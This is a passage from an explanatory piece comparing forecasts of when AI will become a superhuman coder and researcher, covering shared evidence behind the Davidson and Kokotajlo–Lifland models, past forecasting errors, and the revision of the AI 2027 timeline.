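The forecast by Davidson and Houlden and the one by Kokotajlo and Lifland also rely on the same evidence. In March 2024, five current or former employees of AI companies estimated how much 30 fast copies of every colleague would speed up progress. Both forecasts use these estimates and an informal poll of six AI safety researchers about working with a tenth of their computing power. Both also assume that software accounts for about half of recent progress. If these opinions or the assumption are wrong, both forecasts will be wrong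 in the same direction.

The FutureSearch forecasts and the AI Impacts survey provide more separate judgements, but the forecasts came from only three or four people, and the survey measured something else.

### How good were the earlier forecasts?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of the second step, so forecasters can be judged only on their predictions about the first, which include large errors in both directions. Good's dates were decades too early. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, and the AI Futures Project thinks their forecasts have held up well compared with those of their contemporaries.

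More recent forecasts based on computing power have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Davidson's 2023 model originally put AGI at 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the same model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its model put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. By December, the replacement model's median was about 2032. The largest difference between the two forecasts is five years, and the AI Futures Project attributes only about one of those years to revised inputs. It attributes about two to the old model overestimating how much AI would help before it could do all the coding, partly because of a programming error and partly because the model left out diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about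 a year, and accounting for experiments added about another. Lifland had already suspected mistakes in the old model and chosen a later date, 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth.

The new date could still be too late. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress on benchmarks was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. The acceleration METR has since found at Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown, though it covers only one company and the two years haven't passed yet.

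The first direct test of these forecasts could come before superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman AI researcher about four months after a superhuman coder, and the FutureSearch forecasters expect one after about seven months. If it took several years instead, the *AI 2027* forecast of a one-year transition would already be wrong.
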